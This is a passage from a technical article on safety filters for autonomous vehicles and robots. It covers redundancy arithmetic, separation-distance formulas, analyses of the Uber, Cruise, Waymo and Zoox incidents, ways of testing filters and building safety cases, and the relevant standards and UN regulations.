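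Mobileye gives a theorem for this arrangement. If each system fails with probability at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combined system fails with a probability of order ε². The reason is that one failure is never enough. If only the primary is wrong, the guardian rejects its answer and the fallback gives a correct one. If only the guardian is wrong, both of the possible answers are correct. At least two of the three systems must fail, and there are three such pairs, so the probability is at most

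3ε².

If each system fails once in 1,000 cases, the combination fails at most three times in a million.

This depends heavily on the primary and the guardian failing independently. If one in a hundred of the primary's failures has a cause that also makes the guardian fail, these shared causes alone produce ten failures in a million, more than three times the total under independence. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* explains that, to keep failures separate, the company has built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. A production car combines the two systems. This should help a lot, but dense fog can still affect cameras and lidar together, and both systems may be poor at recognising the same unusual object.

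Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes an extra layer that checks the main system's planned trajectory using separate perception and algorithms, then decides whether to intervene (Zoox, 2026). This layer could therefore detect a cyclist that the main system missed.

A Zoox job advertisement, *Senior Software Engineer*, adds that this collision avoidance system processes raw sensor data with geometric algorithms and deep learning. It checks the car's intended path for near-collisions using the vehicle's existing sensors, so one blocked sensor could impair both systems.

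The advertisement also says that the system reacts to "imminent" collisions. Zoox's description doesn't specify whether the system checks the stopping distance or waits until a crash is close, which could be too late. The Next Web (2026) notes that Zoox doesn't publish the safety figure its fleet achieves.

### The case for relying on the learned model

Some developers give the learned model a larger role. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*.

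Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, explained Tesla's reasons in a public post in October 2025. He argued that human driving judgements are easier to learn from data than to write as rules, and that a hand-designed boundary between perception and planning can lose information the planner needs. In one of his examples, a driver has to choose between going through a large puddle and briefly entering the oncoming lane. A filter with a simple rule against entering that lane would force the car through the puddle even if the oncoming lane was clear.

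Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standards at Waymo's scale. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since stricter standards would favour the company with the most driving data. Mobileye, another competitor, objects that an end-to-end network may learn bad habits, such as rolling through stop signs, because they are common.

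These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a developer can put a safety filter behind an end-to-end network. "End-to-end" describes how the planner works and doesn't rule out a separate check. Elluswamy's argument is much stronger against detailed rules of good driving than against a check that the car can still stop before hitting something.

### Robots that stop when people come close

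Traditional factory robots shut down completely when a person gets too close, which is safe but hurts productivity, according to eWeek's *Nvidia's New 'Halos' System Aims to Make Robots Safer Around Humans* (2026). Speed and separation monitoring is more flexible. It lets a robot work without a fence as long as it keeps a minimum distance from people. This distance depends on how fast the robot and the people are moving.

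The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates most of that specification. If speeds are constant until the robot brakes, the required distance is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + B + C + Z.

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the sensors and controller take to react, T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and B is the distance it covers while stopping. C allows for a part of the body that the sensor may miss, and Z covers errors in the measured positions. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, it normally assumes 1.6 m/s.

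Suppose a fixed arm moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3 seconds. A mobile robot moves at 1.5 m/s, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at only 1 m/s² to avoid tipping its load. Both use a scanner near the floor that can detect legs but not an outstretched arm, so the engineers set C to 0.85 metres.

| Part of the distance | Fixed arm | Mobile robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking until the robot has stopped | 0.64 m | 2.72 m |
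| Robot moving before it brakes | 0.10 m | 0.30 m |
| Robot braking | 0.15 m | 1.13 m |
| Outstretched arm | 0.85 m | 0.85 m |
| Measurement error | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Total | 1.84 m | 5.10 m |

This is a switching filter, with the distance check as the monitor and a protective stop as the fallback. The formula assumes that the person keeps walking towards the robot until it has stopped. After that, the person may touch it.

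Manufacturers certify the parts that perform this function, such as the scanner, the safety controller and the stopping circuit. A common requirement is performance level d, which allows between one dangerous failure per ten million hours and one per million hours. This rate covers equipment failures, not mistaken assumptions about how people move. The company that installs the robot must also assess the whole application, including the tool and the workpiece, because a certified arm is still dangerous when it holds a knife.

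As with other safety filters, the planner itself needs no certificate, so a vision-language-action model could in principle run behind a standard safety scanner.

A mobile robot using this method can stop too often to do its work. A fixed arm works in a known space, and engineers can measure how long it takes to stop with its heaviest load. A mobile robot's stopping distance changes with its load, the floor and the slope. Its scanner has to distinguish people from furniture, or the robot will stop for every chair. Even with perfect recognition, the robot in the table would have to stop whenever somebody came within about five metres, which rules out working at full speed in most homes. At 0.3 m/s it would need only about 1.9 metres, so the method is still practical for slow robots.

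Many tasks proposed for learned planners also require the robot to come close to people, for example to hand over a cup. For these tasks, ISO/TS 15066 offers another method, which permits contact if the force and pressure stay below limits for each part of the body. But a push within those limits can still spill hot soup. A humanoid robot may also fall on somebody if the protective stop cuts the power to its legs.

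The distance formula works outside a factory as long as its inputs are correct, but those inputs are harder to guarantee there and the distances are often impractical. NVIDIA, which sells an alternative, goes too far when it argues that traditional safety methods, built for structured environments, can't work once robots work outside cages.

### Uber's delayed braking

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash.

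The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it failed to predict the path correctly.

The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact but held back braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had designed it not to brake at full strength if full braking could no longer prevent the collision.

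The car was travelling at about 19 m/s when the delay began and about 17 m/s when it hit her. Braking at 7 m/s² from the start of the delay would have cut the impact speed to about 8 m/s, ignoring the time the brakes need to respond. The delay removed a second of braking whether the alarm was false or real.

The record doesn't show a safety filter failing. The closest thing to one, the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, was off because Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. One reason was that the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the encounter with its emergency braking on. The car avoided the collision in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

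The safety board found that the probable cause was the safety driver looking at a phone instead of watching the road. It also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers as contributing factors.

### Cruise's pull-over after a collision

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres and reaching nearly 8 mph.

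In a recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, Cruise said the car's collision detection software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. The software therefore instructed the car to pull out of traffic instead of staying where it was.

Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact, because a car left in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The software planned to pull over because it had wrongly classified the collision as this kind of impact, but a person was under the car, so any movement was dangerous.

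If the software can't reliably tell whether someone is under the car, the fallback has to be safe either way. After a collision, this usually means staying still until a person has checked. Cruise's recall remedy kept the car stationary after this kind of crash.

### Waymo's entries into closed freeway lanes

Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times in April 2026. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

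Waymo says that in the May entries the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The first is a perception error. The second concerns priorities, much like the penalties that determine which constraint a filter violates when it can't satisfy them all. If the penalty for entering the closed lane is too low compared with the penalty for staying near another hazard, the software will enter the lane even when it has detected the cones.

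In June, Waymo updated the software on all 3,871 affected cars to recognise construction zones better, give those zones higher priority and slow down when the car might be in one. But *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the problem returned, with at least eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo released another update on 6 November, and a few days later three cars entered lanes closed off with cones.

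California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), the state cited two incidents. Three cars entered a closure on Highway 101, and on Highway 280 a driver filmed a Waymo trying to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

Waymo then issued two recalls covering 4,488 cars. One concerned closed lanes, and the other cars that didn't stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Three months earlier, Waymo had used an officer's hand signals at a crash site as an example of why its software needs vision-language models.

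Waymo says its validation layer checks traffic law, but the recall report on the April and May incidents doesn't mention the layer, so it doesn't show whether the layer failed. The layer may have had no rule about closed lanes, missed the cones along with the planner, or rated the other hazard as worse.

Two other recalls involve different parts of the driving software. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the cars could correctly detect a flooded lane on a faster road but then only slow down when they should have stopped. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars stopped for school buses but moved off again before the buses had switched off their flashing lights or withdrawn their stop arms. Designers of switching filters must likewise choose the condition for returning control to the planner.

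### When stopping is the hazard

In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox after two of its test vehicles braked suddenly and motorcyclists rear-ended them. Both riders suffered minor injuries. Zoox later recalled 258 vehicles over unexpected hard braking and updated their software.

The following-distance formula from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety shows how hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose a car is travelling at 13 m/s and a motorcycle is following at the same speed, 13 metres (one second) behind. The rider takes a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the car brakes at 8 m/s², the rider needs a gap of about 16.5 metres and hits the car. If the car brakes at 4 m/s², a gap of six metres is enough.

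If a car brakes hard and a rider behind hits it, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety would hold the rider responsible for following too closely, but that doesn't prevent the injury. A filter that checks only what is ahead treats hard braking as free of risk. To compare the risk of hitting an obstacle with the risk of being hit from behind, the filter has to include traffic behind the car in its state. It can then brake earlier and more gently when the obstacle is far enough away.

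Where the car stops matters too. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* describes a Zoox robotaxi that, in August 2025, made a wide right turn and crossed partly into the opposing lane. A fallback that only braked to a stop from that position would leave the car in the path of oncoming traffic.

Delaying the brakes, as Uber did, makes false alarms less disruptive but real emergencies worse. Braking hard at the first alarm, as in these sudden stops, protects people in front of the car but endangers people behind it. Changing the braking threshold reduces one risk by increasing the other, while better perception reduces both.

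### What Waymo's crash statistics measure

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, driven up to the end of June. Its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. In an earlier analysis of well over 100 million miles, Waymo reported a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries.

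These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the roads where they operate. The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Human drivers in the United States average roughly one death per 80 million miles, so they would typically have only three or four fatal crashes in 270 million miles. With numbers that small, luck has a large effect on any comparison.

The crash rate measures the combined effect of everything that keeps the cars out of crashes, including the planner, the sensors, the maps, remote assistance and Waymo's choice of where to drive. It therefore doesn't show how much the validation layer contributes. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and Schnelle (2023) likewise describe Waymo's safety case as a set of layers that together support the claim that no unreasonable risk remains.

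The layers' effects can't be separated this way. Suppose one fleet's planner proposes a fatal trajectory once every 10,000 miles, and a filter stops 99 per cent of them. A second fleet has no filter, but its better planner proposes a fatal trajectory only once every million miles. Both fleets would have one fatal crash per million miles. To measure the filter's contribution, Waymo would have to publish how often the filter intervenes and what would have happened without it.

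A crash rate also leaves out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. According to Waymo, the entries into the closure on Highway 101 caused no collisions or injuries, but California considered the cars an imminent hazard to the public.

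## Testing a filter and arguing that it is safe enough

Developers measure what a safety filter contributes by running the same scenes with and without it, then changing one part of the system at a time. Crash statistics can't show this contribution. The test results go into a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle or robot is safe enough for its operating domain.

### Measurements to report together

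A useful test report gives at least these results:

- Failures: the share of runs in which the system entered the failure set.
- False refusals: the share of safe actions that the filter changed.
- Interventions: how often the filter changed an action, and by how much.
- Task completion: the share of runs in which the robot did its job without a failure.
- Hazard types: all of the above for each kind of hazard separately.

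Any one of these measures can mislead. A filter can avoid all collisions by always stopping the robot, or all false refusals by never acting. In AL-Sunni and colleagues' drone simulations, the worst-case filter had no collisions but never let the drone reach its goal. A low intervention rate may mean that the planner is good, or that the filter misses most of a bad planner's unsafe actions. The rate also depends on how testers count interventions. At ten checks per second, three seconds of emergency braking could count as one intervention or thirty. A robot can also finish its task after knocking over a glass, so only runs without a failure should count as completed.

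False refusals are the hardest to measure, because testers have to work out what would have happened if the filter had not intervened. In a simulator, they can go back to the moment of the intervention and apply the planner's action, followed by the best available fallback. If that avoids a failure, the refusal was false. With a recording from a real road, the answer depends on a model of how other drivers would have reacted.

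A filter can have a high average success rate even if it never detects one type of hazard. If it faces 10 pedestrians on unlit roads and 990 vehicles, and prevents every collision with a vehicle but none with a pedestrian, its success rate is 99 per cent. Similarly, in Mootz and colleagues' maze, the filter on the planner's latent met its overall target despite doing badly on the block.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines three complementary measures. Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard is what remains, and availability cost is the performance that the system loses. Suppose a planner fails in 40 of 1,000 runs without a filter and in 10 with one, while completed tasks fall from 900 to 850. Per 1,000 runs, the safety gain is 30, the residual hazard is 10 and the availability cost is 50. Because safety gain is a net figure,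 it would also be 30 for a filter that prevented 35 failures and caused 5 new ones, so testers should also compare each run with and without the filter.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies these measures to single images from camera-based aircraft landing. It counts an image as dangerous if the detector misses an object or reports one that isn't there. These scores are useful for comparing monitors, but they can't be converted directly into crash rates, because a crash usually takes many misses in a row.

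### Changing one thing at a time

The table lists a sequence of tests with invented results. Every test with a filter, except the one with real perception, uses the true state, which comes from a simulator or, in a laboratory, from motion-tracking cameras.

| Test | Failures in 1,000 runs | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 200 | How much the filter has to prevent |
| Filter with the true state | 2 | Faults in the safe set, monitor, fallback or software |
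| Filter with real perception | 15 | Errors and delays in perception |
| Filter with deliberate model errors | 2 inside the bounds, 90 outside | Whether the margins work, and what happens beyond them |
| Filter with a hostile planner | 30 | Gaps in the monitor that the ordinary planner rarely reaches |

The safety-filter theorem predicts no failures when the filter has the true state and a correct model. Two failures in 1,000 runs therefore indicate a mistake, such as an invalid barrier function, a solver that ran out of time or a run that started outside the safe set. Testers should find the cause instead of accepting the low failure rate.

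Switching to real perception adds 13 failures, so most of the remaining problem is in perception. In Agarwal's tests with a moving hazard, by contrast, perfect perception prevented only a small share of the collisions, which suggested that the filter was the main problem. Simulated images may be easier or harder for a detector than real ones, so developers also need to test perception on real recordings.

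To test the filter against model errors, engineers weaken the brakes, lengthen the delay or add weight. The number of failures shouldn't rise while the errors stay within the bounds that the filter allows for. Testing beyond those bounds shows how quickly protection is lost. The cautious filter from the earlier example brakes when the sensor reads 34.6 metres, which is enough for a car at 15 m/s that can brake at 4 m/s². If the delay and the sensor error are at their worst, a car that manages only 3.9 m/s² hits the obstacle at about 2.4 m/s, and one that manages only 3 m/s² hits it at 7.5 m/s.

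Engineers can also inject faults into the software. *Safeguarding autonomous systems*, by Müller, Jung and colleagues, describes a method that randomizes, freezes or inverts values and then checks whether the system still meets its specification. To test a filter, engineers might freeze the distance reading or repeat an old planner command.

A filter can be tested with a hostile planner, which is designed to cause failures. The planner can be a simple rule, such as always steering at the nearest obstacle, or a network trained with a reward for every crash. In theory, the filter should prevent failures whichever planner it is used with. If the hostile planner causes 30 failures and the ordinary one causes 2, the filter's monitor is approving dangerous actions in states that the ordinary planner seldom visits. The next version of the planner might visit them often. This test therefore gives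 the best evidence about how the filter will work with future planners, although finding no failures may only mean that the search was poor. The test is most important for learned filters, because a hostile planner can search for states where the value network is wrong.

### What a clean record shows

If a filter fails with probability p in each run, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when

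p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 runs without a failure, testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent.

Showing that the failure rate is below one per million hours requires about three million hours of driving without a failure. That would take 100 vehicles almost three and a half years of driving day and night. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Hess and colleagues cite estimates that automated driving would need hundreds of millions of miles of testing to meet its usual targets.

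The filter also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If it fails once per million hours on average, it has only a 5 per cent chance of completing three million hours without a failure. Even a filter ten times better has about a one in four chance of failing the test.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Repeating ten scenes 100 times each gives 1,000 runs, but these may provide little more information than ten runs would. Ten runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 26 per cent. Likewise, even if the filter had stopped for all ten pedestrians in the earlier example, it might still miss a quarter of pedestrians on unlit roads.

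Repeated attempts to pass the test also weaken the evidence. A filter with a failure rate of 0.3 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing the 1,000-run test by luck. If developers test ten versions that all have this rate, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one passes. They should therefore settle on a final version first and test it on scenes that they haven't used for tuning.

Developers need much less driving if they test the planner and the filter separately. If the planner creates no hazard in 30,000 hours, it probably creates at most one per 10,000 hours. If the filter then handles 300 staged hazards without a miss, it probably misses at most 1 per cent. Multiplying the two bounds gives at most one failure per million hours, with at least 90 per cent confidence, from a hundredth of the driving needed to test them together. This works only if the filter handles the planner's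 real hazards as well as it handles the staged ones.

### When the planner and the filter miss the same hazard

Like the trajectory scorers described earlier, a filter may overlook the same cyclist as the planner. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

Suppose the planner creates a hazard once in 10,000 hours. If the filter misses 1 per cent of hazards whatever their cause, the system fails once per million hours. Now suppose that 10 per cent of the hazards come from a blind spot that the two components share. The filter misses all of these and 1 per cent of the rest, so its miss rate is

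0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109.

The system then fails 10.9 times per million hours, about eleven times as often. Even if the filter missed only 0.1 per cent of the other hazards, the system would still fail 10.1 times per million hours. Halving the shared blind spot instead would reduce this to about 6.

Staged hazards can easily miss situations in which the planner and the filter fail together. A foam dummy on a test track in daylight, for example, is visible to both. The right test cases are hazards that the planner itself created, because the result then doesn't depend on assuming that the two fail independently. But at one hazard per 10,000 hours, collecting 300 of them takes three million hours of driving, which staged tests were meant to avoid.

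An easier check is to give both components the same recorded scenes and count the objects that both miss. Suppose the recordings contain 10,000 objects, of which the planner's perception misses 500 and the filter's misses 200. If the errors were independent, both would miss about 10 of the same objects. If they both miss 120, the filter misses 24 per cent of the objects that the planner misses, compared with 2 per cent of all objects.

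Even with separate sensors, the two components may share training data, a map, a clock or a power supply. They may also share an assumption, for example that nobody walks on a motorway.

### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how well people could control it. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, and D has the strictest development requirements.

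The standard lets engineers divide a level D requirement between sufficiently independent components, a process called decomposition. They can develop two components to level B each, or develop one to level D and the other under ordinary quality management. The second option suits a safety filter, with the filter developed to level D and the planner under quality management, because there is no accepted way to develop a large learned planner to level D. The engineers must then show that the filter and planner have no significant common cause of failure, and that the planner can't disturb the filter, for instance by overloading a shared computer.

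Decomposition doesn't help when a network works as designed but still fails to recognise a cyclist, because no part has broken. As Hess and colleagues explain, ISO 21448 extends the analysis to such shortcomings. Engineers repeatedly look for situations that trigger them and revise the specification and the operating domain. This takes a long time and can't guarantee that they find every such situation.

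ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, comes closest to describing a safety filter. According to Hess and colleagues, it requires logic that supervises the AI and keeps it within set limits, possibly with a backup function that contains no AI. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists the topics the case must address, but it doesn't prescribe a design or set pass-or-fail limits for performance.

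Hess and colleagues also identify the part of the risk that a filter reduces. They break down the rate of severe harm into

(rate of dangerous behaviour) × (chance of a critical event) × (chance that it is uncontrollable) × (chance of severe harm).

Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 hours and somebody is in the way one time in ten. The filter fails to control 1 per cent of these events, and half of the uncontrolled ones cause severe harm. The result is

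0.001 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0000005 per hour,

or one case of severe harm in two million hours. A filter mainly lowers the chance that an event is uncontrollable. This chance would be zero if the engineers knew every possible disturbance and measured everything exactly, but Hess and colleagues accept that a real filter can only reduce it. Hazards that the filter itself creates, such as hard braking in front of a motorcycle, need a calculation of their own.

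### The UN regulation on automated driving

Safety cases will soon be compulsory for automated cars in many countries. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) summarises two parallel texts that a United Nations forum on vehicle rules approved on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 will be binding in places that approve vehicles before sale, such as the EU and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada can write into their own law.

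Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force and will become law in late January 2027 at the earliest. The United Nations (2026) formally notified the member countries of the draft on 30 July, and they have six months to object. More than a fifth of them would have to object to block it. The June vote was unanimous, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so objections on that scale are unlikely.

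The rules apply to systems that do all the driving within their operating domain, not to supervised driver assistance like that in the Mercedes CLA. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. The authority reviews the claims, arguments and evidence in the manufacturer's safety case. The rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the safety case, audits of the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring of cars in use, according to a UN session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A manufacturer can therefore use a safety filter as part of its argument, but the filter has no special status under the rules.

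Manufacturers will have to report events such as collisions, driving outside the operating domain and emergency manoeuvres, so some of a filter's hard stops may appear in these reports. Sandhu and colleagues add that the framework rules out software that changes its driving behaviour by learning on the road. It is unclear whether this rule affects adaptive filters, which re-estimate quantities such as friction as the car drives.

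Crashes are too rare to give an early warning, so the European Commission has studied measurements that do. In a paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), researchers used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from recorded driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that a randomly chosen crash has a more dangerous value than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. A filter already calculates a safety margin at every step, so recording it would take little extra work.

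Regulators haven't decided how to treat end-to-end planners. In October 2026, Japan proposed examining whether these planners need their own requirements, because investigators may be unable to reproduce a planner's decision or find the cause of an accident. The topic is on the agenda for a meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December, and GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2029 as the deadline for final amendments.

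### Certifying the filter instead of the planner

A safety case that relies on a filter has to support several separate claims.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The failure set includes the important hazards | Hazard analysis and accident records |
| The filter prevents failures if its state and bounds are correct | Proof, plus tests with the true state and a hostile planner |
| Perception errors stay within the margin | Tests with real perception, by type of hazard |
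| The brakes and delays stay within their bounds | Measurements across the operating domain |
| The planner and the filter rarely miss the same hazard | Counts of coinciding misses |
| These claims stay true after release | Logs from vehicles in use |

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification ("Did we build the system right?") from validation ("Did we build the right system?"). The proof belongs to verification, but most of the other claims in a safety case concern validation, so a developer who presents only the proof has left out most of the case. Among the 40 papers that Müller and colleagues review, some assume reliable hazard detection, and one assumes that a simulator never rates an unsafe control rule as safe. In a safety case, these assumptions are claims that need evidence.

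There is still a good argument for certifying the filter, because the proof of the braking rule covers every combination of gap and speed, which no number of tests could do. However, Hess and colleagues warn that for a complicated system, certifying the safe set may take as much work as validating the controller itself. They consider it an open question whether certifying the filter saves work overall.

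A more serious objection is that the filter's perception is usually learned too. If a network has to detect a pedestrian before the filter can brake, safety still depends on an unproved network, now in the filter rather than the planner.

Part of the answer is that the filter's network has an easier job. It has to detect solid obstacles and how far away they are, but it doesn't have to identify them or work out what a good driver would do next. Laser or radar can do some of this without learning. The network also doesn't need to be nearly perfect. In the example above, the whole system reached one failure per million hours with a filter that missed 1 per cent of hazards. 300 trials can support that miss rate, whereas testing the whole system takes three million hours.

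That answer depends on the two components failing independently, so developers should put much of their testing effort into cases where both miss the same hazard. It is most convincing for collisions with large solid objects, which a separate sensor can detect in a different way, and least convincing for hazards that only a learned network is likely to recognise, such as a closed lane or a police officer's hand signal. Certifying the filter for those hazards requires certifying the network, and proofs about braking distances do not make that easier.
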